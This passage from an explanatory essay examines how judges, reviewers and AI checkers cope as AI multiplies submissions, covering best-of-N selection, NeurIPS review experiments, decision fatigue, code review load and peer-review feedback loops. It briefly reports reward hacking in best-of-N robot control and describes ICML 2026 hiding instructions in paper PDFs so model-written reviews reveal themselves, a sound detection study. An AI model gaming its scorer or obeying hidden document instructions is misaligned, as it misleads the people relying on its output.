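Here *a* is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, πT + (1 − π)F. With the running example's 4% base rate and the careful judge, one attempt gives a correct answer 3% of the time, ten attempts 19%, and fifty attempts 25%, after which more attempts don't help. A pool of fifty contains a correct answer 87% of the time, but the checker can't reliably identify it.

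Iyengar found a gap of this kind in real data. When Llama-3-8B, an older and fairly weak model, made thousands of attempts at competition mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems. Accuracy from choosing the most common answer stayed near 43%.

More attempts also help less than you would expect from simple probability, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. Llama-3-8B solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced a correct answer for 96% of them. They actually did so for 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

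AI judges also often make the same mistakes as one another. On a related set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges, and taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one made almost no difference. On difficult science questions, where a majority accepted fewer of the wrong answers, majority voting raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points. Filtering can also lower success when there are few attempts to choose from. A coding agent that had one attempt at each software problem fixed 32.5% of them without a filter and 25.1% with one, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead.

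A system can take the highest-scoring answer instead of any answer that passes. The cap then depends on precision among the very highest scores, according to *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper also proves that results from small pools generally can't predict results from large ones. On one school mathematics question, several checkers performed almost identically with up to three attempts and then diverged. A journal that has tested its reviewers on 500 submissions should be similarly cautious about predicting how they would handle 5,000.

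Generating more attempts can even lower quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the standard method of picking the top-scoring attempt first improved results, then worsened them as the pool grew. Results kept improving when uncertain scores were penalised, a correction similar to Smith and Winkler's. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the pool grew, the selected actions were increasingly ones whose scores were too high. Choosing with some randomness among high-scoring actions helped only modestly.

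Better AI may raise the base rate of good entries, which improves precision, while making the remaining bad entries harder to catch, which reduces it. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which pass the standard tests are more likely to be correct when a stronger model wrote them. But Iyengar found that a stronger model's *wrong* programs are also more likely to pass. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, and those it does write are closer to correct.

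### When a larger pool helps

A larger pool helps most when checking takes little effort and the checker almost never passes a bad entry. *QED* (2026) describes a system that produced 214 candidate mathematical proofs across 18 research projects. An AI checker based on GPT-5.5 passed 17 of them, and experts accepted all 17, so the experts had 17 proofs to read instead of 214. However, 17 successes are consistent with a true precision of around 85%, and the experts' verdicts don't show how many good proofs the checker rejected. For proofs written in a formal language that a computer can check step by step, F, the rate at which bad entries pass, is practically zero. Precision therefore stays near 100% however low the base rate falls, though the check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

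The more a bad choice loses relative to what a good one gains, the less often the checker can pass bad entries. If a good choice gains B and a bad one loses C, accepting entries yields a net gain on average only when precision exceeds C/(B + C). An employer for whom a bad hire costs four times what a good one brings in needs precision above 80%. The careful judge's 25% precision in the second pool is enough only when a mistake loses less than a third of what a success gains, as might be true for a company trying out cheap advertising designs.

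A larger pool helps a selector who wants the single best entry if higher scores still mean higher quality among the top-scoring entries, and if judges can examine each entry as carefully as before. Dorner et al. and Gui et al. prove that, under these conditions, adding entries of the same kind never lowers the winner's expected quality. A selector can test the first condition by having new judges closely examine the highest-scoring entries from past rounds.

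The added entries also have to be about as good as the old ones, or at least include some that are better than anything the selector would otherwise have received. In the table above, leaving 900 entries unread was harmless because the remaining 100 were as good on average as the whole pool. In the running example, a random 500 entries from the second pool include about 20 good ones, while the original 500 had 100. Leaving entries unread saves the judges' time, but it can restore the base rate only if the judges can tell which entries to leave out.

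## How human judges perform under load

The calculations so far assumed a level of noise in the judges' decisions. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice measured on a large scale how much reviewers disagree even when they aren't overloaded.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). For each duplicated paper, they recruited twice the usual number of reviewers, split them at random into two groups, and gave each group its own area chair, a senior reviewer who recommends a decision. The committees did not know about the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes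 and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, gives that experiment's detailed counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

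If the conference had rerun its reviewing with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. Some of the split decisions were on papers that could fairly have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for papers that area chairs had marked as borderline, the share of split decisions in 2021 fell from 23% to 16%. But the 23% figure counts 118 papers withdrawn after review as agreements. Among the 764 papers that received two decisions, 27% split.

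The two committees agreed least about which papers were best, which is the judgement a contest with a single winner relies on. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

Careless reading can't explain all of the disagreement. In a related survey, co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, though they presumably knew the papers well. Giving one reviewer more time won't remove differences in taste, but adding reviewers can average them out.

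Individual reviewers agree much less than committees do. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found a correlation of 0.264 between reviewers' overall scores for the same paper, in a sample of 984 submissions to the review system that serves the main computational linguistics conferences. They cite an even lower figure, 0.180, for ICLR. In the model from the previous section, two judges' scores correlate at 1/(1 + s²), so a correlation of 0.264 means that the noise variance is 2.8 times the variance in quality. Averaging helps. If one reviewer's score correlates at r with another's, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers correlate at

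kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.264, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.52 between the average scores of groups of three reviewers, and 0.59 for groups of four. The two NeurIPS committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575, close to the prediction, although the papers came from a different field. These figures count everything reviewers agree on as quality, including shared prejudices, so the real noise is probably higher.

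NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no clear change in consistency. But the conference also expanded its reviewing. In 2021 it had more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 submissions, and nearly every paper had at least three reviews. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how overworked reviewers perform. AAAI, a general AI conference, also responded to growth by recruiting more reviewers. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 for the 2026 meeting, while the programme committee tripled to 28,000.

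Recruiting reviewers gets harder as more of them decline invitations. Liu and Tan (2026) build their argument on this trend in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*. Their model assumes that reviews become noisier once submissions exceed capacity. This is plausible, but there are few direct measurements, and the most famous evidence about tired judges is weaker than commonly believed.

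### Fatigue over a working day

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two breaks for food. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour began at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end of a session, and returned to 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they choose the easier option of refusing and leaving things as they are. Refusals took an average of 5.2 minutes, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and had shorter written verdicts.

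If reviewers behaved like this, a paper's chances would depend heavily on its place in the pile. But the order of cases was probably not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say whether the decline was still as large.

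Glöckner also showed by simulation that the decline could appear even if judges never tired. Approvals take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals and begin the next one with an approval. In the simulation, 12% of the cases that deserved approval would fit into a session's last five minutes, compared with 46% of the others. With an overall approval rate of 36%, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be approvals. The simulated decline was similar in shape and size to the real one.

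This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges didn't know its details in advance. Without such guesses, the simulated decline disappeared. It came back when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had done, and let each ruling slightly resemble the one before. Fatigue may still have played some part, but its effect is unlikely to be near 65 percentage points.

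*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites two medical studies with similar patterns, in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue that most such research has two weaknesses: patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, and researchers can choose what counts as fatigue after seeing the data.

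Their own study deals with both. It examined nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care, and a journal accepted the analysis plan before they had access to the data. In the afternoon, nurses who had been at work for about six and a half hours and had taken 26 calls overlapped with nurses who had just started, and calls reached both groups in effectively random order. Fatigue was predicted to make nurses give their usual rating more often, or play safe by rating callers as more urgent. Neither happened to any meaningful extent. The tired nurses' odds of giving their usual rating were an estimated 7% higher, with a plausible range from 6% lower to 20% higher. Comparing calls before and after breaks gave no support for fatigue either. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted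 one.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers around 8 a.m. and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this difference, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue, more likely arose because different people call at different times.

The study did not check whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses might have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. The nurses also had software to guide them through the symptoms. Still, like recruiters going through CVs or editors screening submissions, they made short, repetitive judgements for hours at a time. Their work is less like that of a reviewer who spends an afternoon of their choice on one paper. For either kind of work, the bigger risk late in the day is that judges spend less time on each entry, as there is little reason to think they do much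 worse if they keep spending the same time.

### Rare targets and runs of rejections

When weak entries flood a pool, judges come across good ones less often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how rarity affects searching by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

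Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cancer cases to the normal workload of a breast screening clinic over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who seldom find a target start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. They then miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Suppose scarcity makes the careful judge in the running example stricter, so that they pass 60% of good entries and 4% of bad ones instead of 80% and 10%. From the second pool they would pass 60 good entries and 96 bad ones. Precision would rise from 25% to 38%, and the selector would lose 20 more good entries.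 A grant panel with few awards to give might accept that trade, but a company that needs to hear about every security flaw would not.

In code review, defects are usually the rare target, so the same habit would make reviewers too ready to approve. If most AI-written changes are sound, a reviewer who has just approved forty in a row may well miss a flaw in the next one.

These results may not fully carry over to reviewing papers, because reading a paper takes hours and a visual search takes seconds. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees reviewed some of the same papers. One committee flagged 23 of those papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same ones. Reviewers were clearly unreliable at spotting an uncommon problem, but the experiment can't show whether they would have done better if the problem had been common.

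A judge's last decision can also influence the next one. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that US asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all alternated between yes and no too often. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted asylum to the previous one. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people underestimate how often good or bad cases come in runs, so after several approvals they expect a bad case next. The effect was stronger after longer runs, among less experienced decision-makers, and when incentives for accuracy were weak.

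The loan officers' work is the closest to selection because they assessed written applications. For someone screening a pool of mostly weak entries, the two effects would oppose each other. The rarity of good entries would make the judge stricter, while a long run of rejections would make the next entry seem due for acceptance. But an effect of about three points is small compared with the disagreement between NeurIPS committees, and it matters little for a reviewer who has a month to read three papers.

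### Twice the code, fewer comments

Software companies record every review, so researchers can observe the effects of a rising load more directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are code changes that a developer proposes to colleagues. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

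The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. So each person's capacity for careful reviewing seems to have stayed roughly fixed. Reviewers quickly approved the extra pull requests or left them to a machine.

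Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that quality does not have to collapse when reviewers have twice as much to do.

Reversion is a narrow test, though, because somebody must notice a problem, trace it to a change, and decide to remove that change instead of patching it. It misses undiscovered bugs, code that works now but will be hard to maintain, and good changes that a reviewer wrongly rejected. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible.

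The company also differs from a flooded journal in ways that make reviewing easier. Its submitters were employees who had to keep working with their own code, and AI reviewers checked most of the changes. If 95% of changes are sound, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a precision of 95%, but the same reviewer would have a precision of only 4% in a pool where 4% of entries are good. The flat revert rate may therefore be due more to the employees who wrote the code and the automated checks than to the human reviewers.

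The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and that share held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among "fleet operators", the contributors whose work was most heavily automated, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. People may skip reviews because they are overloaded or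 because they trust the tools.

### Reviewers who hand the work to AI

The software company chose to give much of its reviewing to AI, and many academic peer reviewers have individually done the same. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a detector classed 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found at least some AI involvement in more than half. The detector's vendor did the analysis, but false positives probably explain little of the 21%. When run on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the same detector classed none as fully AI-generated.

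These reviews did not all break the rules, since ICLR (2025) allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. A detector can't show whether a reviewer disclosed the help, or whether they read the paper and formed an opinion before asking a model to write it up. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and Emi argues from this that reviewers had handed over the judging as well as the writing. If AI had only rephrased the reviewers' own opinions, average scores should have been the same. But lenient reviewers might also be more likely to use AI, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

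AI-written reviews may be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rate them above reviews by well-paid experts. But a selector who counts on several independent opinions can get fewer than expected. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so if the AI-generated ones were spread at random, roughly one paper in five received two or more. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, generated AI reviews for 60 of the papers and found that those of the same paper resembled each other more than the human reviews did, which means that averaging them removes less noise.

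ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, found clearer evidence of rule-breaking. Each reviewer worked under a policy that either banned language models entirely or allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers put instructions in every paper's PDF that were invisible to human readers and told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model. The organizers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001, and a person also checked every case.

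The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Of these, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, designated to review on behalf of a submission. The conference rejected the 497 papers linked to these reciprocal reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the method had flagged more than half of their reviews.

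Many others probably went undetected. The method works mainly on people who give the PDF to a model and paste in the answer, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers responded, so the true share could be quite different.

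ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on AI use or a permissive policy. The policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. This measures the effect of the rule, which may be much smaller than the effect of using AI. Some reviewers ignored the ban, and 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy reported a use that it prohibited, so the two groups may have worked in much the same way.

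## Why overload feeds on itself

The calculations so far took the number of entries as given. But entrants choose whether to submit, and their choice depends partly on how well the judges work. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, *v* is what acceptance is worth to the entrant and *c* is the cost of entering, it pays to submit when

p × v ≥ c

When judges are accurate, weak entries have a very low chance *p* of passing, so people with weak entries don't submit them. Noisy judges pass more weak entries by mistake, so submitting becomes worthwhile for more people with weak entries. The extra entries leave judges less time for each one, so judging gets noisier still.

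### An example with three kinds of author

Suppose 1,000 authors each have one paper they could send to a journal. Of these papers, 100 are strong (quality 3), 300 are middling (quality 1), and 600 are weak (quality 0). The journal accepts any paper that scores above 2. Each author would work up to 100 hours for an acceptance, and submitting takes 10 hours, so authors submit if their chance of acceptance is at least 10%. The reviewers have a fixed number of hours, so the variance of the noise in their scores grows in proportion to the number of papers submitted.

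At first only the strong authors submit. A middling paper would have an 8% chance, which isn't quite enough.

Then AI cuts the time it takes to submit a paper to 5 hours. An 8% chance is now worth taking, so the middling authors submit. The reviewers now have 400 papers to read, and their extra mistakes raise a weak paper's chance from 0.2% to 8%, so the weak authors submit too. Faster writing alone would not have attracted them at 0.2%.

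| Papers submitted | Noise variance | Strong paper's chance | Middling paper's chance | Weak paper's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 2 | 76% | 24% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 67% | 33% | 19% |

The journal now accepts about 277 papers, of which 67 are strong. If each submission again took 10 hours, weak authors would still submit, because a weak paper's 19% chance of acceptance would justify the effort. They would stop only if a submission took about 19 hours.

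This outcome depends on the journal keeping the same pass mark and publishing every paper that meets it. If the journal had room only for the 92 papers it accepted at the start, it would have to raise the mark as submissions grew. Even with all 1,000 papers submitted, a weak paper's chance would then be about 4%, too low to justify spending 5 hours. Weak authors would not submit, and submissions would stop growing at 400 papers.

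### Growth that fades and growth that runs away

Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a prestigious journal with a fixed number of places. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and the weakest author who submits has a c/v chance of acceptance. Building on an earlier model of grant competitions, they prove that noisier reviewing brings in more submissions. Suppose reviewing became noisier, but the same authors submitted and the weakest of them still had a c/v chance. All the better authors would then have lower chances than before, so the journal would have empty places. To fill them, it must make acceptance easier, which makes submitting worthwhile for some authors who had stayed away.

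The loop closes if more submissions also make reviewing noisier, as they would if editors had to overwork their best reviewers or recruit less accurate ones. Suppose each extra paper adds enough noise to attract *g* more. If *g* is below 1, an initial surge grows by a factor of

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

With *g* at 0.5, 100 extra papers become 200. If *g* stays at 1 or above, submissions keep growing until everyone who could submit has done so. Bergstrom and Gross think this is unlikely. In their account, the loop makes surges bigger and slower to fade, because the noise from a surge keeps attracting authors after the surge's original cause has gone.

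Rejected papers add to the load when their authors try another journal. When reviews are noisy, authors learn little from a rejection, so more of them try again. Journals that share a pool of reviewers also have too little reason to desk-reject, since each journal gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests but bears only part of the harm from overworking the reviewers.

Liu and Tan adapt this model and find that it can tip over suddenly. In their version, noise variance stays at a base level σ₀² until submissions S exceed reviewer capacity K, and then rises:

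σ² = σ₀² × [1 + 2(S/K − 1)]

When submitting costs 20% of what acceptance is worth, 53% of potential authors submit. That share rises gradually as the cost falls to about 12%, then jumps to nearly 100%. In a scenario meant to represent current trends, with a cost of 8%, the average quality of accepted papers falls from 0.447 to 0.346. The average for all papers, submitted or not, is 0.286.

Unlike in Bergstrom and Gross's model, the journal in Liu and Tan's accepts the top 25% of submissions however many arrive. This removes the limit on places that held submissions back in the example above. A journal with a fixed number of pages is closer to Bergstrom and Gross's model, and a conference that holds its acceptance rate steady is closer to Liu and Tan's.

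More precise reviewing reverses the loop. Weak papers are less likely to be accepted, so fewer authors submit them and reviewers have less to read. When Liu and Tan cut base noise by two thirds and leave the cost of submitting almost unchanged, submissions fall to 46% and average accepted quality rises to 0.481. They also argue that only better precision can rescue a system that has already collapsed, and that only AI can supply it at scale. They report that the system recovers when base noise is roughly halved, but not when capacity is doubled.

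That is hard to reconcile with their own formula. With their baseline capacity of 0.35 and everyone submitting, the noise variance is 4.7 times the base level. Halving the base noise reduces this to 2.4 times the original base, and doubling capacity reduces it to 1.9 times. Capacity affects nothing else in their full specification, so doubling it should work at least as well as halving the base noise. A journal with more reviewers could also give each paper more reviews, which improves precision directly. Accurate reviewing weakens the loop, but the equations don't show that nothing else can.

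### Weak research that imitates strong research

Achim shows that cheaper production can harm reviewing even if the number of researchers stays the same. In his model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts, and decides how deeply to review papers of each scope. Researchers value deep review because it establishes their results. Broad papers take more effort to produce, so the editor can offer them deep review and expect mostly strong researchers to write them.

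Suppose a weak researcher would work up to 60 hours to get a deep review and up to 20 to get a light one. Imitating a strong researcher by writing a broad paper would get the deep review, but it takes 50 hours more than writing a narrow paper. The deep review is worth only 40 extra hours, so the weak researcher writes the narrow paper. If AI cuts the extra work to 25 hours, the weak researcher is better off writing the broad one.

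The editor can respond by demanding even broader papers, but reviewers then have more to check. Alternatively, the editor can make imitation less rewarding by having strong papers reviewed less deeply or weak papers more deeply. Reviewers would establish more if they moved time back to strong papers, but the imitators would then return. Achim proves that keeping the reward for broad papers a fixed amount above the reward for narrow ones eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

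Once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier can only lower verified knowledge (the value that review establishes) or leave it level, even under the best possible policy, if reviewer time is fixed. At that point, the only temptation that still constrains the editor is that of weaker researchers to imitate stronger ones. When papers were slightly harder to produce, imitation was less tempting, so the same policy would have worked and established just as much. The best policy available then must therefore have been at least as good. Verified knowledge levels off if the editor ends up treating all papers alike.

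Reviewers in the model volunteer less time when an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge, which adds to the loss of knowledge. If 10% more reviewer time would establish 5% more knowledge, and the difficulty of giving another hour is proportional to the hours already given, this reduction in time makes the loss a third larger.

The harm arises because the editor cannot observe quality directly. If the editor could, imitating good work would be pointless, and easier production would not reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time. Even so, society might gain overall, because researchers save effort.

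The argument assumes that AI makes papers quicker to write but not to review. Achim finds that tools that save reviewers time raise both quantities again. The argument also assumes that reviewers volunteer for the sake of science and that authors want scrutiny. An author who only wants another line on a CV might prefer a light review, so the model doesn't describe that author well.

### Acceptance that loses its value

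An author gains from acceptance partly because readers trust the journal's choices. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, make that trust depend on what the journal accepts. Let N be the number of genuine papers that reach reviewers and Z the number of junk papers, meaning flawed or trivial ones. If reviewers accept junk at ψ times the rate at which they accept genuine work, the journal's precision is

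N / (N + ψZ)

Junk submissions lower precision and lengthen the wait for a decision. Some genuine authors then go elsewhere, which lowers precision further and gives others a reason to leave.

In Bichler and Gopal's numerical example, there is at most 1 unit of genuine papers, and reviewers can handle 1.5 units in total.

| Junk papers | Genuine papers | Genuine share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
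| 0.10 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 65% |
| 0.68 | 0.29 | 30% |
| Slightly more | 0 | 0% |

The last step is sudden because genuine authors depend on one another to keep acceptance valuable. Reducing the junk afterwards doesn't bring them back, since nobody gains by being the first to return. More junk also makes the journal less able to recover from temporary shocks. With 0.1 units of junk, it recovers if genuine submissions stay above about 0.01, but with 0.4 units they must stay above about 0.07.

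These figures assume that ψ is 1, meaning that reviewers accept junk as readily as genuine work. If reviewers never accepted junk, the trap would disappear and only the longer wait would drive authors away. The same journal would then keep some genuine authors until junk reached about 1.4 units, close to its entire capacity, by Bichler and Gopal's formula. Even with ψ at 1, a journal survives if its junk stops increasing while it is still low. Authors may have less reason to leave if other outlets are also filling with junk.

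An AI screen could help by removing junk and taking over routine checks. In the model, the average wait is 1/(μ − M), where reviewers can handle μ papers a week and M papers a week reach them. The screen shortens the wait only if

increase in μ + papers removed > additional papers that reach reviewers

Suppose reviewers can handle 10 papers a week and receive 9, so the average wait is a week. The screen raises their capacity to 11 and cuts the number they receive to 8, which reduces the wait to a third of a week. If two more papers a week then get through the screen, the average wait returns to a week.

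Papers attracted only by a shorter wait can't use up all the time a screen saves, because their authors would lose interest as the wait returned to its old length. The whole saving disappears only if something else also attracts submissions, such as easier writing or the higher prestige of a journal with a good screen. A screen that checks only for errors is especially vulnerable to this, since it lets through papers that are correct but trivial.

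### Which links have evidence behind them

The best-supported link is the one from easier production to more entries, which rests on studies of authors who adopted language models. Whether more entries mean more work for each judge depends on where the entries come from. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community with language models. When new researchers increased submissions, the load after ten years was 2.07 reviews per active reviewer, close to the baseline of 2.25, because the newcomers also reviewed. Resubmitted papers and the extra papers that AI helps existing authors write bring no new reviewers.

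ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for the main computational linguistics conferences, shows what happens when reviewers don't keep pace. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives these figures:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
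| Submissions per reviewer | 1.2 | 1.6 | +32% |

The organizers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave authors with several submissions more reviewing to do. Bergstrom and Gross expect both changes to make reviewing noisier, and the organizers acknowledged that quality might suffer. They refused requests for a lighter load but let authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

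The letter describes the problem as too many good-faith papers, a "luxury problem". It doesn't say that weak authors were submitting in the hope of getting lucky. Some of the increase may be seasonal, since the organizers ask authors to use cycles with lower demand.

According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), the share of review invitations accepted on ScholarOne fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled, so reviewers still agreed to about the same number of reviews, and the lower acceptance rate alone doesn't show the withdrawal in Achim's model. Silverchair, the company behind ScholarOne, says the pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. Together, the figures suggest that the average person in the pool received about 30% more invitations and agreed to about a third fewer reviews.

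So the total supply of reviews seems to have been roughly flat, though editors had to work harder to get them. Reviewers also began accepting fewer invitations well before language models. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, according to a study that Achim cites. Reviewers may be withdrawing because their work achieves less, but they may also just be getting more requests than they have time for.

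There is little direct evidence that a heavier load makes judging noisier. Neither the NeurIPS experiments nor the software company's revert rate showed such an effect, though neither was a strong test. The size of the effect also matters for remedies. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) finds that removing some papers by lottery before review improves what gets published, but only if review quality falls enough as load rises.

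So far, the evidence that noisier judging attracts more weak entries comes only from models. NeurIPS submissions surged after the 2014 experiment showed how noisy the conference's judging was, but interest in machine learning was growing so fast that we can't tell from this whether the noise attracted anyone.

The claim that good authors leave a journal that accepts junk also rests only on models. The drop in human-written papers at *Organization Science* is consistent with it, but those authors may have started using AI instead of leaving.

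## What contest theory says about entrants and prizes

In the models of overload above, people choose only whether to submit. Contest theory, a branch of economics, also covers how hard they work once they enter, and how an organizer can influence both choices by limiting the number of entrants or changing the prizes.

### How many people enter

The economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest works like a raffle. Entrants spend effort, measured here in dollars, and each one's chance of winning a prize V equals their share of everyone's spending. Each entrant stops at the point where one more dollar would raise their expected winnings by less than a dollar. With n equal entrants, that point is

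effort per entrant = (n − 1)V/n²

Each entrant wins V/n on average, which leaves a profit of V/n² after effort. If entering also has a fixed cost c, people keep entering until this profit equals c, at n = √(V/c).

Suppose n people compete for a prize of V, and the organizer values a dollar of effort at one dollar and pays k to judge each entry. Total effort is V − V/n, so one more entrant adds only about V/n², and the best number of entrants is √(V/k). With a prize of 10,000 and judging costs of 100 per entry, that number is ten. If entering also costs 100, exactly ten people enter. If AI cuts the cost of entering to 1, the number of entrants rises to 100.

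| | Entering costs 100 | Entering costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 10 | 100 |
| Effort per entrant | 900 | 99 |
| Total effort | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Cost of judging | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total effort minus judging | 8,000 | −100 |

The organizer gets 10% more effort for ten times as much judging. Entrants as a group gain nothing from the lower cost, because they still spend the full 10,000 on entering and competing. An entry fee of 99 would bring the number of entrants back to ten.

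Only the fixed cost affects how many people enter. If AI made the work cheaper but entering still cost 100, ten people would enter and each would get more done for the same 900.

In the raffle, all entrants are equally able, and the losers' effort is worth as much as the winner's. An organizer who needs one good design cares mainly about the quality of the best entry.

### Less effort each, but more tries

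Early models of research contests, by Taylor (1995) and by Fullerton and McAfee (1999), led to the advice to restrict entry, possibly to just two competitors, because everyone works less when more rivals reduce their chance of winning. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, accepted that effort falls but pointed out that each extra entrant is another try at the problem. Whether the extra tries make up for the lost effort depends on the kind of problem and on what the organizer wants.

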